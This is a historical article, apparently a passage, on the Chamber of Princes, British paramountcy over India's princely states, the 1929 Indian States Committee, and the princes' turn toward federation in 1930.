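# The Chamber of Princes and the Failed Indian Federation of 1935

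## Who were the Indian princes, and what power did Britain leave them?

The Chamber of Princes was an advisory assembly where the rulers of India's princely states met between 1921 and 1947 to raise shared concerns with the British Crown. These hereditary Indian princes ruled their states under British supremacy. Britain directly governed the provinces that made up the rest of the country, known as British India. In 1935 the British Parliament passed the Government of India Act, which would have joined the provinces and the princely states in one federation if enough princes agreed to join. The princes refused the terms in 1939, and the federation never began. Britain left India in 1947, and by 1950 the princes had lost their ruling powers.

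The princely states took up about two-fifths of India and held a little over a fifth of its people. The usual count of 562 territories comes from the Indian States Committee (1929), which the British government had appointed to examine its relations with the princes. The committee sorted the territories by their place in the Chamber.

| Class | Number | Area (square miles) | Population | Revenue (crores of rupees) |
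|---|---|---|---|---|
| States whose rulers sat in the Chamber in their own right | 108 | 514,886 | 59,847,186 | 42.16 |
| States whose rulers elected twelve members between them | 127 | 76,846 | 8,004,114 | 2.89 |
| Estates and other holdings with no seat | 327 | 6,406 | 801,674 | 0.74 |

A crore is ten million rupees, about £750,000 at the time. The 108 princes with seats of their own had 86 per cent of the land and 92 per cent of the revenue. The 327 estates averaged under twenty square miles and about 2,450 people. Of these, 286 lay in Kathiawar and Gujarat in the west, where British-appointed officers exercised much of the jurisdiction for groups of estates.

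Ashton's *British Policy Towards the Indian States* (1977) illustrates the range in the states' size with two extremes from an official note of 1931. Hyderabad, in the south, covered 82,698 square miles, as much as England and Scotland together, and had over 14 million people. Veja-no-ness, an estate in Kathiawar, covered 0.29 of a square mile and had 184 people. Only twenty-eight states had more than half a million inhabitants. Gun salutes marked the rank of the larger states. In the 1930s five had the maximum of 21 guns: Hyderabad, Mysore, Kashmir, Baroda and Gwalior. Bikaner and Patiala, whose rulers were prominent in founding the Chamber, had 17.

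Much of this map was accidental. In the south, Indian conquerors had removed the small rulers before the British arrived. In central and western India, land was still changing hands in 1817, when the British defeated the Marathas, the leading power there. Lord Hastings, then Governor-General (the head of British government in India), recognised whoever held each piece of ground, with no general enquiry into titles. *The Native States of India* (Lee-Warner, 1910) gives an example from the Mahi Kanta district. In 1820 the British took over the management of Baroda's tributaries there, working from the lists of the army that collected the tribute, and treated everyone on the lists as a state. Neighbours in much the same position, who happened to stay under Baroda, became its ordinary subjects. One of the new "states", Magona, was later split into twelve shares among heirs.

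Most princes ruled their states as autocrats. The law combined local custom, statutes modelled on those of British India, and the prince's decrees, and a prince could appoint or dismiss judges and ministers at will. There were exceptions and limits. Mysore, Travancore and Baroda had legislative councils, which could discuss bills and suggest amendments. In Udaipur, the estates of twenty-eight great nobles covered more than half the state. Some rulers also differed in religion from most of their subjects. A Hindu maharaja ruled a mostly Muslim population in Kashmir, and a Muslim prince, the Nizam, ruled a mostly Hindu one in Hyderabad.

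### Protection in exchange for isolation

The arrangement between Britain and the princes was an exchange, and the agreement that the East India Company made with Udaipur in January 1818 was typical. The Company, a trading corporation that governed for Britain until 1858, promised to protect the state. In return, the ruler promised to act in "subordinate co-operation" with the British, submit disputes to their arbitration, and supply troops when they asked. He could not negotiate with other rulers without British approval, though he could still write to friends and relations. Udaipur would also pay a quarter of its revenue in tribute for five years, and three-eighths permanently after that. The ruler would keep absolute power within his state, and the British would have no jurisdiction there.

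Britain came to protect the princes against revolt as well as invasion, which Ashton regards as the essential flaw of the system. Earlier rulers had kept power by defending their territory and meeting at least some of their subjects' needs. Princes who could rely on British troops to put down a rising had much less reason to meet those needs. In 1879 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, was already complaining of the princes' "freedom from fear of the consequences of lax and injurious administration".

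The princes' isolation from one another drew less comment, but it mattered just as much for anything they might later attempt together. For about a century, a ruler with a grievance took it to a British officer alone and could not join with a neighbour who had the same grievance.

The protection was not always dependable either. From the 1830s to the 1850s the Company annexed several states, some for misrule and some because a ruler had died without a direct heir. The last was Oudh in 1856, a year before the great revolt broke out. Most princes stayed loyal during the revolt, and Lord Canning, the first Viceroy (the Governor-General's title as the Crown's representative), wrote in a despatch of 1860 that states such as Gwalior and Hyderabad had served as "breakwaters to the storm". He therefore gave the rulers sanads, formal grants from the Crown, that allowed them to adopt heirs, and annexation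 stopped. In the same despatch, however, Canning reserved Britain's right to step in and correct serious abuses, which made supervision of the princes' rule official policy.

### Paramountcy and "usage"

London and Delhi shared the management of the princes. In London, the Secretary of State for India, a minister answerable to Parliament, headed the India Office. In Delhi, the capital from 1912, the Viceroy headed the Government of India and managed relations with the states himself. He worked through the Political Department, whose officers served as residents and agents to the states. Before the First World War it had only about 180 officers, whom it shared with the branch for foreign and frontier affairs. Seven in ten came from the Indian Army and the rest from the Indian Civil Service. Many lesser states dealt first with a provincial government, such as Bombay's. From 1937 the Viceroy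 had a separate title, Crown Representative, for dealings with the princes.

These offices exercised paramountcy, the supremacy that Britain claimed over the states. It included a right to intervene in them, but nobody had fixed the limits of that right. Written agreements were a poor guide to those limits. Only forty states had treaties. Others had an engagement or a sanad, and some had no document, only the British practice of treating them as states. Even a clear treaty might not hold for long. In 1800 the Company declared that it had "no manner of concern" with the Nizam of Hyderabad's relations, subjects or servants. But by 1804 it had successfully pressed for the appointment of a particular chief minister, and in 1820 British officers began supervising the Nizam's districts.

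Officials filled the gaps with "usage", meaning accumulated practice. According to Lee-Warner, who had served as a political officer and later advised the Secretary of State, when a dispute with one state forced the government to put a principle in writing, it wrote the principle into that state's treaty alone, then consulted it when the same question came up elsewhere. His example is the Gwalior treaty of 1844, which reduced the state's army on the reasoning that a ruler under British protection did not need a large one. Although Gwalior was the only state that had signed it, Lee-Warner read the clause as a general rule for any state in similar circumstances, and saw "nothing unjust" in doing so.

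Britain could also extend its authority through regulation. The states were not British territory but remained subject to British "influence", as Saksena (2020) puts it in *Jousting Over Jurisdiction*, and disputes over their legal status were frequent. One dispute concerned an 1879 law that required a licence to capture wild elephants. A year later, according to Saksena, the Government of India issued rules applying the law to an area that included the state of Keonjhar.

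In 1877 the Government of India defended usage by arguing that a long and uniform practice shows the real relation between two parties, provided the party it works against has acquiesced. The argument is respectable in general but weaker here, because a state had little means of refusing. Britain had forbidden it to combine with others, and Lord Reading, as Viceroy, told the Nizam in 1926 that the Crown decided every dispute between itself and a state. Sir Robert Holland, the acting head of the Political Department's secretariat, conceded much of the point to the princes in 1919. He said that the process had been "to some extent arbitrary" and that the government had not always sought their consent, partly because getting their combined assent in a reasonable time would have been impracticable. A century of British policy had contributed to that difficulty.

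British officials usually justified leaving the rules unwritten by saying that conditions changed. Railways, telegraphs, salt, opium and currency all required the co-operation of states that lay among British districts, and no one drawing up a list in 1800 could have foreseen them. Lee-Warner thought that even a full catalogue of every treaty and grant would leave some obligations out. Ashton also argues that usage served mainly "to promote Imperial interests". The two explanations are compatible, since vague powers were useful to Britain as long as it had the right to interpret them. When princes asked for a definition in the 1920s, the Indian States Committee answered that paramountcy "must remain paramount".

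For most of the period after 1909, the princes had wide sovereignty in practice because Britain had decided not to interfere with it. British officers did not run the states day to day. Khan (2024), in *Princely States and the Making of Modern India*, notes that historians have been shifting their focus from paramountcy to the princes' sovereignty.

### Non-interference and its abandonment

In the half-century after 1857, Britain freely used its right to intervene in the princely states. It deposed several rulers, including the ruler of Baroda in 1875. When a prince died leaving a child as heir, British officials or a council they had chosen ran the state and took the opportunity to remodel it. Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, pressed the princes hardest. He privately called them "unruly and ignorant and rather indisciplined schoolboys", expected them to work at governing, and in 1904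 objected to an official reference book that described them as sovereigns.

Sir Denis Fitzpatrick at the India Office thought this dangerous. He argued that if the princes became mere office-holders under the Crown, Britain would have to answer for everything they did and would end up governing in their place. He also thought the princes would notice the change at once and that it might drive them to another revolt. His colleagues agreed, but they never officially told Curzon because they wanted to avoid a row.

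The growth of nationalism led Britain to interfere less in the princes' states. Curzon's partition of Bengal in 1905 set off a militant movement, which also put pressure on the moderates who led the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation. Lord Minto, Curzon's successor, wanted reliable allies and thought the princes were the most likely candidates. Speaking at Udaipur in November 1909, he announced that British policy was, "with rare exceptions", one of non-interference in their internal affairs. He said reforms should come from the princes themselves, without pressure to copy British methods.

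Harcourt Butler, Minto's Foreign Secretary, turned the speech into rules for political officers. He wrote that an officer's best work was "very often what he has left undone". Officers were not to come between a prince and his subjects, encourage petitions against him, or inspect his administration unless he wished it. They could act only against gross misrule, and even then should rely on personal persuasion for as long as possible.

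The policy took full effect only after 1919. The Government of India then took over relations with many states from the provincial governments and cut the number of political posts, so that one officer might be responsible for a vast group of states. In the ten years before 1929, it intervened actively in eighteen cases and deprived three rulers of their powers.

Contemporaries and historians disagree about how this restraint affected the states. The Indian States Committee was pleased with it. Among the 108 leading states it counted thirty legislative councils and forty high courts, though it admitted that some of the reforms it listed were still "on paper". It also saw a growing sense of responsibility among the princes. But Butler himself headed the committee, which accepted only written statements from the associations that claimed to represent the states' subjects and declined to hear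 them in person. Ashton concludes that standards of administration fell rapidly. He cites Udaipur and Alwar, where officials had identified misgovernment long before they acted, and repeated warnings from provincial governments and senior political officers. As Ashton grants, those who gave the warnings had their own status to protect, but their predictions proved more accurate than the Committee's optimistic view.

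Lord Linlithgow, who became Viceroy in 1936, began to doubt the policy of non-interference within months. His doubts became a firm view when supporters of Congress carried their agitation into the states. In January 1939 the ruler of Aundh, a small state in the Deccan, tried to head off his critics with a constitution under which an elected assembly could dismiss his ministers. The Political Department had given him no advice, and Linlithgow feared that other small states would hurry to make their own terms with Congress. In February Linlithgow wrote to Lord Zetland, the Secretary of State, that "the great mistake" had been to relax control after Curzon, and that Britain and the states were now suffering the consequences of "thirty years of laissez-faire". The next month the Maharaja of Bhavnagar asked him how to begin reforming his state, and Linlithgow had no answer. By April he had decided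 that non-interference "must be abandoned".

This diagnosis was right about the princes' weakness but a little too simple about its cause. The guarantee against revolt was much older than Minto's speech, and intervention had only limited the guarantee's effects. Many of the smallest states also could not have paid for a decent administration under any policy.

Britain did not publicly announce the change, because doing so would have amounted to admitting failure and might have driven the princes towards Congress. The new measures applied chiefly to small and medium-sized states. Those with a yearly revenue under ten lakh (one million) rupees were to share police, courts, schools and health services with their neighbours. Rulers were to limit their personal allowances to a tenth of revenue and publish annual budgets. There were too few officers to carry out these measures, and most had no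 experience of revenue or finance because they had been instructed for thirty years to stay out of the states' affairs.

After war came in September 1939, Congress turned its attention elsewhere and the princes lost interest. Some groups of states set up joint police forces or courts, mainly in case the agitation returned. Others found even that difficult. Among the small Punjab states, the Nawab of Loharu was reluctant to join with the Nawab of Pataudi because he envied Pataudi's fame as a cricketer. The India Office observed in 1941 that "no ruler will willingly sink a portion of his separate sovereignty" in a joint concern, and neighbours seemed the most suspicious of one another.

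## What was the Chamber of Princes, and what did it win before 1930?

The first proposals for a council of princes came from viceroys. In 1905 Lord Curzon planned one to discuss only the states' contribution to the troops they kept for imperial service, but he resigned before he could set it up. In May 1906 his successor, Lord Minto, suggested to John Morley, the Secretary of State, that a council of princes could be a "possible counterpoise to Congress aims".

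Sir Denzil Ibbetson, the Lieutenant-Governor of the Punjab, warned that if a council left the princes free to confer, they might unite against the government. Morley shared this worry and also expected the princes to seek government secrets. Minto then proposed a mixed council of princes and landowners from British India, but the rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda refused to sit with people they considered inferior, including other princes. Many political officers thought they could already tell the Viceroy whatever he needed to know about the states. Morley finally offered a trial if Minto could devise a workable scheme with the leading princes, but Minto let the matter drop.

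### From wartime conferences to a Chamber

The most persistent lobbyist for joint consultation was Maharaja Ganga Singh, called "Bikaner" after his state, as princes were at the time. He had reason to distrust officials. He had understood that the restrictions on his ruling powers would last two years, but the government kept them until 1907. His first political agent, Sir Charles Bayley, used to demand reports on petitions from Bikaner's subjects. In January 1914 Bikaner asked that the princes meet before the legislature of British India decided anything that affected the states. Lord Hardinge, then Viceroy, found "a good deal of rubbish" in Bikaner's note but saw no harm in letting princes discuss something "anodyne", such as how to run a state while its ruler was a child.

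The subject proved more contentious than Hardinge expected. In February 1916 a committee of three rulers and three officials recommended that a prince who came of age should be able to revoke any measure taken during his minority. That October, forty princes met in Delhi at the first Conference of Ruling Princes and Chiefs and endorsed the idea unanimously. But by then Bayley sat on the council that advised the Secretary of State in London, and he thought it absurd to let young rulers undo reforms. In 1917 the Secretary of State, Austen Chamberlain, made the Government of India strike out the clause and send him the agenda of future conferences in advance. The princes lost their first joint gain within a year because the officials who had agreed to it in Delhi needed London's consent.

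By this time the Political Department had come to support a council. In 1914 John Wood, its senior official, had been unable to imagine princes taking part in the regular machinery of government. But in May 1916 he recommended a purely advisory body as a "safety valve", which he thought would give minor grievances an outlet and discourage princes from communicating behind the backs of political officers. Ibbetson had wanted to keep the princes from talking to one another, but Wood assumed they would talk anyway and preferred to have them do it in front of the Viceroy. He also wanted to keep the goodwill the princes had shown in the war.

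Bikaner spent the spring of 1917 in London as a member of the Imperial War Cabinet, where he argued for self-government in British India. Chamberlain warned him that a more popular government in Delhi would claim more control over the states than the existing one did. Bikaner took the warning seriously and from then on wanted constitutional guarantees before any closer union with British India.

Edwin Montagu, who replaced Chamberlain that July, was the ally the princes needed. He disliked the overbearing manner of many political officers, and his favourite prince was the Maharaja of Alwar. In August he declared that Britain's aim was responsible government "in India", wording that mistakenly included the states. At the second princes' conference, in November, Bikaner asked for a chamber to safeguard the states' rights.

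Bikaner, Alwar, Patiala and Nawanagar drew up the scheme. They presented it to Montagu and Lord Chelmsford, the Viceroy, in February 1918, at a meeting that no prince from southern India attended. Montagu and Chelmsford adopted most of the scheme's outline in their report on constitutional reform later that year.

### The founding documents

Reference works date the Chamber to 1919, 1920 or 1921. George V (1919), in *Formation of the Chamber of Princes*, announced his assent to the Chamber on 23 December 1919, along with the new constitution for British India. The Viceroy and some princes then spent 1920 drafting the rules. The Chamber could not meet until 8 February 1921, when the Duke of Connaught, the King's uncle, opened its first session in Delhi.

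A ruler had his own seat in the Chamber if his dynasty held a permanent salute of at least eleven guns, or if the Viceroy judged that he had full or nearly full powers within his state. Under these rules, 108 princes had their own seats. Another twelve members were elected, each representing about eleven smaller states. Bombay had four of the elected seats, Bihar and Orissa three, the Punjab and the Central Provinces two each, and Central India one.

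According to Panikkar's *Indian States and the Government of India* (1932), the princes with full powers asked Chelmsford to separate them from the rest before the Chamber was set up, and he replied that the salute list, though imperfect, was the only classification available. Panikkar, a historian who also worked for the Chamber, thought that sorting the states by their actual rights would require searching the Political Department's secret archives closely. Membership therefore depended largely on a scale of honours that Britain controlled.

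The Viceroy presided over the Chamber, and its members elected a Chancellor and a pro-Chancellor each year. The full Chamber usually met once a year. In his message of February 1921, George V promised that the Viceroy would consult it freely on matters that concerned the states in general, or the states together with British India or the Empire. He barred it from the internal affairs of any state or ruler, and from the relations of any single state with the government. The second exclusion did more damage, because most of the princes' complaints were about what officials had done to a particular state.

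Attendance and voting were voluntary. The Viceroy could also invite an absent prince to record his views afterwards, so a ruler lost very little by staying away. The Indian States Committee noted that the Chamber's decisions did not bind the princes, either as a body or individually.

A Standing Committee carried on the Chamber's work between sessions. It was originally to have five members: the Chancellor and one prince each from Bombay, Central India, Rajputana and the Punjab. At its first session, the Chamber enlarged the committee to seven and replaced the regional seats with election on merit.

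The ruler of Bikaner was Chancellor from 1921 to 1926, and the ruler of Patiala from 1926 to 1931. Only the rulers of Bikaner, Patiala, Nawanagar and Bhopal ever held the office, according to Open Magazine's *The forgotten third chamber of Parliament*. Published lists conflict for the 1930s. One widely circulated list shows Nawanagar in office continuously from 1933 to 1943, which cannot be right because Panikkar's record of Patiala's chancellorship, reprinted as Panikkar (2024), covers a second term from 1933 to 1936. The genealogical site Royal Ark ends that term in 1935 and adds a third in 1937–38.

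The princes were disappointed with what they had obtained. The foreword to the Chamber of Princes' *The British Crown & the Indian States*, a statement of their case from the late 1920s, called the Chamber "merely the shadow of a name". L. F. Rushbrook Williams, Patiala's foreign minister, wrote the foreword. He complained that the Chamber had no initiative and had not controlled its own rules of business until 1928. He said the real work took place in informal conferences around the annual session, at a building the Standing Committee rented in Delhi. He thought one gain was larger than anyone had realised at the time, which was official recognition that princes had a right to consult one another. This was a fair claim, since the princes had endured a century of enforced isolation.

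### Who stayed away, and who spoke for the rest

Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Indore, Jaipur and Udaipur refused to take part. Gwalior's ruler sat on the first Standing Committee, although some accounts list Gwalior among the states that refused. Hyderabad's absence mattered most, since it had nearly a fifth of the total population of the states.

The Nizam of Hyderabad said he did not want other rulers advising on questions that affected his state. He argued that every prince was a sovereign and entitled to deal with the British directly. The Gaekwar of Baroda objected to a common code of practice, which he expected to have a "levelling and corroding influence" on states with superior treaty rights. In 1918 Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda and Kashmir were the only states that corresponded with the Government of India through a first-class Resident of their own, with no other office in between. The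 objections were reasonable from the rulers' standpoint, because the largest states already had the best access and some of the strongest treaties, and they risked both by joining a body in which they would have only a few of the 120 votes.

The members who did attend felt similarly about the states below them. When the smaller states asked for more places at the first session, Bikaner replied that the princes feared being "flooded and out-voted by the lesser Rulers", and Alwar warned that some might stop coming if their views did not carry the weight due to their position.

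This left the middling states of Rajputana, western India and the Punjab in charge. In November 1921 the Standing Committee consisted of the rulers of Bikaner, Patiala, Alwar, Nawanagar, Cutch, Palanpur and Gwalior. Only Gwalior was a state of the highest rank. Most of the other members were Rajputs of old lineage, who looked down on its ruler as a Maratha of humble descent, although he had supported their cause for years. He resigned in 1924 and did not return.

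Ashton calls the founding of the Chamber a triumph for the eloquence and persistence of this small group. They could talk easily to senior British officials, lived within reach of Delhi, and, with Montagu's encouragement, took their complaints straight to ministers in London. Chelmsford, the Viceroy, told Montagu that he took such complaints with a grain of salt. Patiala had protested constantly about interference by his political agent, L. M. Crump, but when Crump had to go on leave, Patiala asked to have him back, saying they had always been the best of friends.

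### Small gains and large refusals

The scheme of 1918 is a useful measure of the Chamber's progress, since the princes had written it themselves.

| What the four princes asked for in 1918 | Position when the Indian States Committee reported in 1929 |
|---|---|
| A chamber to protect the states' rights | Met from 1921, with advisory powers only |
| A board of princes to advise the Political Department | The Standing Committee held talks with officials but could not direct policy |
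| Tribunals for disputes between states, or between a state and the government | The government accepted an advisory procedure in 1920 and never used it |
| An inquiry before a prince lost his powers | The government had undertaken to offer one |
| A joint committee with the legislature of British India | Never met |

The princes also wanted the government to write down the rules it applied to them. In September 1919 five princes and two officials began work on twenty-three practices that the princes said infringed their rights. Alwar wanted to start from first principles by defining each side's position. Sir George Lowndes, the legal member of the Viceroy's council, preferred to compare existing practice with the treaties point by point. As a compromise, the Maharao of Cutch proposed beginning with the twenty-three practices and keeping Alwar's method in reserve.

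They soon settled four points: princes' foreign tours, their purchase of houses in British India, telephone lines in the states, and the taking of evidence there for British Indian criminal cases. The princes added a note to the report insisting that treaties were the only test of a state's rights, and that no practice could alter them if the princes had no say in it.

By 1929 the number of settled points had risen to nine. The Indian States Committee blamed the delay on procedure, because whatever the Standing Committee agreed with officials then went to the provincial governments and political officers, who reopened it. The princes and officials also disagreed more fundamentally about the old treaties. When Patiala pressed in January 1924 for a settlement based on principles, the new Political Secretary, Thompson, warned that a thorough study of the treaties might justify even stricter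 control. The princes were counting on the treaties to support their position, but Thompson had some grounds for doubting that they would, since many of them contained a promise of "subordinate co-operation".

The Chamber's clearest success was a law protecting princes from hostile criticism in the press. The Press Act of 1910 had protected both the princes and the government from such criticism, but in 1921 an official committee recommended repealing it. Princes could still have sued a newspaper, but they thought it beneath them to appear in court. In November 1921 the Chamber asked for special protection. Only Gwalior dissented, arguing that the request advertised the princes' weakness. The government repealed the Act in 1922 and that September introduced a bill to protect the princes. The Legislative Assembly rejected it, but Lord Reading, Chelmsford's successor, made it law the next day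 under his emergency powers.

Gwalior had a point, since the princes owed the new law to a Viceroy's power to overrule elected members, and they could see that a later government might repeal it too. They therefore wanted to deal with the Viceroy alone, as the Crown's representative, rather than with the Viceroy in council, which was the government of British India and might one day have to answer to elected politicians. Alwar had asked for this change in July 1921. Reading replied that the change was unnecessary because the Viceroy so rarely consulted his council about the states.

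Bikaner meanwhile tried to settle the states' future before Parliament's review of British India's constitution, due in 1929. In May 1922 he proposed a round-table conference between the Viceroy and selected princes. Thompson advised that this would imply equality between the princes and a viceroy, which he considered impossible. In July 1924 Bikaner asked instead for informal talks, followed by a committee that could report by the spring of 1925. He warned that the princes might otherwise end up worse off than the Loyalists in Ireland. Reading refused again, saying that informal talks would create a "camarilla", or inner clique, in the Chamber, though a small group already ran it. His real reason was that he did not want to decide the states' future four years before British India's.

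The Chamber was most united on money. In January 1926 it unanimously backed the Maharaja of Bharatpur, who claimed a share of the customs and salt revenue for the states. Goods for the states came through British Indian ports, and the states' people paid import duties they had no say in setting. Thompson thought the claim fair, since duties had risen sharply after India adopted a protective tariff in 1922. His colleagues on the committee that examined it disagreed, pointing out that the states kept their own income tax and that many also levied inland customs. The princes wanted a say in tariff policy as well as the revenue, but for that they would have to join a customs union and, with it, some kind of political federation, which they did not want at this stage.

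### Reading's letter to the Nizam

The worst setback of these years came from a dispute over Berar, in which the Chamber had no part. Berar's four districts, with about three million people, belonged to Hyderabad, but Britain had administered them since 1853 and had held them since 1902 on a perpetual lease, for twenty-five lakh rupees a year. In 1923 the Nizam asked for Berar back and offered its people responsible government. Reading refused in March 1925. The Nizam then asked for a court of arbitration, arguing that outside foreign affairs his government and the British one "stand on the same plane".

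Reading answered on 27 March 1926 that the Crown's supremacy in India was "not based only upon treaties and engagements" but existed independently of them, so no ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal. Britain could intervene inside a state where imperial interests required it, or where misgovernment seriously harmed the people, and any internal sovereignty a prince had was subject to these powers. A court of arbitration could therefore only advise.

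Reading meant the other princes to hear this. In January he had told London that many of them were coming to believe their treaties made them allies of the Crown with complete internal independence, and he arranged to publish the correspondence. The Nizam had avoided the Chamber so that other rulers could not affect his position. In pursuing his own case, he drew a ruling from the Viceroy that damaged theirs, and they had no way to restrain him. Negotiating alone did not win him Berar either.

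Panikkar held that no state with full internal autonomy would accept the Political Department's practice as law, and that states often yielded to it only because Britain was stronger. This probably describes what the princes believed, but the argument gave them no remedy.

### The case before the Indian States Committee

Lord Irwin replaced Reading in April 1926 and was much more willing to talk. In May 1927 he met six princes and their advisers at Simla, the summer capital. They asked for an inquiry by a committee that would include princes and state ministers. Irwin reported that their only unanimous feeling was a "cordial dislike of Alwar". Lord Birkenhead, the Secretary of State, agreed to an inquiry but appointed three British members: Sir Harcourt Butler, who had written the rules of non-interference under Minto, the lawyer W. S. Holdsworth and the financier Sidney Peel.

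Birkenhead had also settled the main question in advance. On 15 December 1927, the day before he appointed the committee, he told Irwin to make clear to Butler that there could be no retreat from Reading's letter. He wrote that it might be wise to protect the princes against a future Indian government, but "we cannot afford in the meantime to entrench them against ourselves". This instruction weakens the report as an independent judgement on paramountcy, whatever the merits of its arguments.

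The princes had been asking for an inquiry since 1924, yet when the Indian States Committee reached Delhi in January 1928, it "found that the Princes had no case ready". The Standing Committee had no permanent office or secretariat, and many states had no properly arranged archives. The rented building that Rushbrook Williams described housed the Chancellor's office only while the Chamber was in session. Butler and his colleagues agreed to tour the states first and hear the princes' case in London later in the year.

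To prepare it, the Standing Committee created a Special Organisation under Rushbrook Williams, Panikkar and Kailas Haksar, a minister of Gwalior. It also engaged Sir Leslie Scott, a leading English barrister and member of Parliament, whose fees came to an estimated £100,000. The whole inquiry cost the government about £16,000.

According to the Chamber of Princes, more than three-quarters of the members with their own seats supported the joint case. Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Travancore, Cochin and several others replied separately. Many of the seventy written replies to the committee raised boundary claims, salutes and titles, which the committee had no power to settle.

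Scott put the case in October and November 1928, arguing that the states had once been fully independent and that each kept every power it had not expressly given to the Crown. He said they had given up control only of foreign affairs and of external and internal security, so Britain had no general right to interfere in anything else. He also proposed a council to take over direction of the Political Department. Its members would be three princes or ministers, two Englishmen with no previous experience of India, the Political Secretary and the Viceroy. It would meet with the Viceroy's existing council on matters that affected both the states and British India.

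The Spectator thought that the princes' moderation and dignity had made a considerable impression in London, but the committee rejected the core of their argument. It replied that nearly all the states had been subordinate to the Mughals, the Marathas or the Sikhs before the British arrived, and that Britain had created some of them itself. This was a serious objection to Scott's starting point. The committee also held that the princes, by listing so many grievances, had admitted a wider paramountcy than Scott allowed. This argument was weaker, because someone who complains that an official has exceeded his powers does not concede that the official had the right to do so.

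The committee had a stronger case against the proposed council. British India would not accept equal voting with the states, whose population was much smaller, and many rulers would object to taking orders from other princes. The committee also said the Chamber had to remain consultative because the states had not reached any real agreement among themselves.

The report, published in March 1929, still contained some gains for the princes. The committee accepted that the treaties bound the Crown and that officials should read each one separately, instead of applying one state's treaty to another as they had in the past. It said that Britain should not override a state for the benefit of British India alone. It also recommended that the Viceroy deal with the princes without his council, as Alwar had requested in 1921. Most important for the princes, it recorded its "strong opinion" that Britain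 should not transfer them, without their agreement, to a government responsible to an Indian legislature. The Nehru Report, a draft constitution proposed by a conference of Indian parties in August 1928, had called for such a transfer.

Panikkar could therefore write that the government now recognised that obligations ran both ways. That reading is generous, because the committee declined to define paramountcy and upheld usage as a source of British power. The committee also said that if a widespread popular demand for change arose in a well-governed state, Britain would be bound to suggest reforms that satisfied it, although it would keep the prince on his throne. This alarmed even princes who had taken little interest in the legal argument, because they thought it would encourage agitators.

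### The session of February 1930

In October 1929 Irwin announced that the British government would invite representatives of British India and of the states to a conference in London on the constitution. The Standing Committee saw an opportunity, since the conference could hardly succeed without the princes. When the Chamber met in February 1930, its proceedings were public for the first time. Patiala, the Chancellor, welcomed the invitation and then attacked Butler's report. He accused Butler's committee of going "further than the most ardent champion of the Political Department" and said its findings should have no authority unless the Chamber agreed to them. The rulers of Alwar, Bikaner, Kashmir and Nawanagar made similar speeches.

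Irwin thought the princes had made a tactical error by openly attacking paramountcy. He believed many people in British India regarded it as the only protection the princes' subjects had, so the attack would win the princes no friends there. Sir Robert Holland, now at the India Office, thought the speeches were more calculated. He concluded that the princes considered the committee's advice against transferring them already secured, and meant to demand limits on paramountcy in return for co-operating in a federation. At his suggestion, the new Secretary of State, William Wedgwood Benn, instructed Irwin in March to tell the princes that if paramountcy was still open to discussion, so was the advice against transferring them.

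## Why did the princes offer to join a federation in 1930?

Congress gave the princes bargaining power by refusing to attend the London conference. On 23 December 1929 its leaders, Mohandas Gandhi and Motilal Nehru, told Irwin that they would come only if the conference met to draft a constitution for India as a Dominion, a self-governing member of the Empire like Canada. Irwin could not promise that, and eight days later Congress chose civil disobedience and complete independence instead. The government now badly needed the conference to succeed with those still willing to attend. The princes on the Standing Committee attacked paramountcy in the Chamber in February 1930 and meant to make their help conditional on settling it.

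The princes were not thinking of joining a federation soon. In the middle of 1930 Sir John Simon's commission, which had been reviewing British India's constitution, reported that an all-India federation could only come slowly. It proposed an interim Council of Greater India, where the states and British India could discuss common concerns. On 14 and 15 July members of the Standing Committee, together with representatives of Hyderabad, Mysore and Baroda, met Irwin at Simla. They told him that federation might possibly be the best solution, but that they should accept the proposed council "without hesitation", subject to safeguards. They also wanted a settlement of paramountcy even if the central government stayed as it was.

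Because Irwin believed that the princes did not want an immediate federation, he did not think they had much to bargain with. He indicated that future viceroys would deal with the states separately from their council, and he agreed to discuss paramountcy after the London conference. The Indian States Committee had advised against transferring the princes to an Indian government. Benn warned that this advice was still open to discussion, but Irwin did not pass the warning on. An India Office minute concluded that the princes "have on the whole scored". On 1 October Irwin still predicted that the princes would want "some consultative machinery before they burn any boats".

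### The plans of August and September

Kailas Haksar and K. M. Panikkar, of the Chamber's Special Organisation, were the first to change course. In August they finished a draft of their book *Federal India*, which proposed full responsible government for British India, meaning ministers who answered to an elected legislature. A federal council would deal with matters that concerned both British India and the states. The states would have complete autonomy in everything else, and a supreme court would protect it.

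This plan largely explains why autocrats would volunteer for a union. Delhi set customs duties and other common policies without consulting the states, and a federal council would give the princes a say in them. The princes most resented the Political Department's undefined right to intervene inside their states, and they expected a court applying written rules to restrain the department. They would formally give up some sovereignty but hoped to gain more freedom in practice.

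Sir Mirza Ismail, the Dewan (chief minister) of Mysore, proposed a similar constitution for reasons other than paramountcy. Late in August, at a conference of South Indian states in Bangalore, he complained that Simon's commission had surrounded federation with "the misty twilight of a distant future". He wanted full autonomy for the provinces, a responsible central government with some temporary safeguards, and a closer association between British India and the states. He was worried about the growing number of people in the states who spoke out against autocracy, and a conference of the states' subjects was meeting in Bangalore at the same time as his own. Mysore also paid Britain a heavy tribute, which he thought a federation might reduce.

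Hyderabad's interest in federation began with a British official, Lieutenant-Colonel Terence Keyes, who became Resident there in February 1930. Keyes thought that self-governing provinces would grow into a powerful British Indian federation. He expected this to encourage regional movements in Maharashtra, Andhra and Berar, which might attack the Muslim elite that ruled Hyderabad. The state also had no coast. States in Rajputana and in central and western India could trade through the ports of Kathiawar, but Hyderabad, like Mysore, depended on the goodwill of the provinces around it. Keyes therefore advised the Nizam to acknowledge paramountcy and enter an all-India federation at once, while he could still influence its policies.

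The Nizam was receptive, since he had already been studying a commercial treaty of 1802 that promised him a free port at Masulipatam, on the Madras coast. He was less frank about paramountcy, and was willing to let Britain keep unlimited powers over the states in general, provided it did not use them in his own. On 9 July he telegraphed his delegation that he would join a federation with suitable safeguards, but the message came too late to affect the talks at Simla.

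Keyes had asked to attend the talks, and when officials refused he accused the Political Department of sabotage. In 1936 R. A. Butler, a junior minister at the India Office, also suspected that some officials in India had "hoped to see the idea overlaid at birth". More likely, Irwin and his advisers did not take the proposal seriously. They distrusted both Keyes and the Nizam, and the other princes and ministers at Simla had just accepted the much weaker council.

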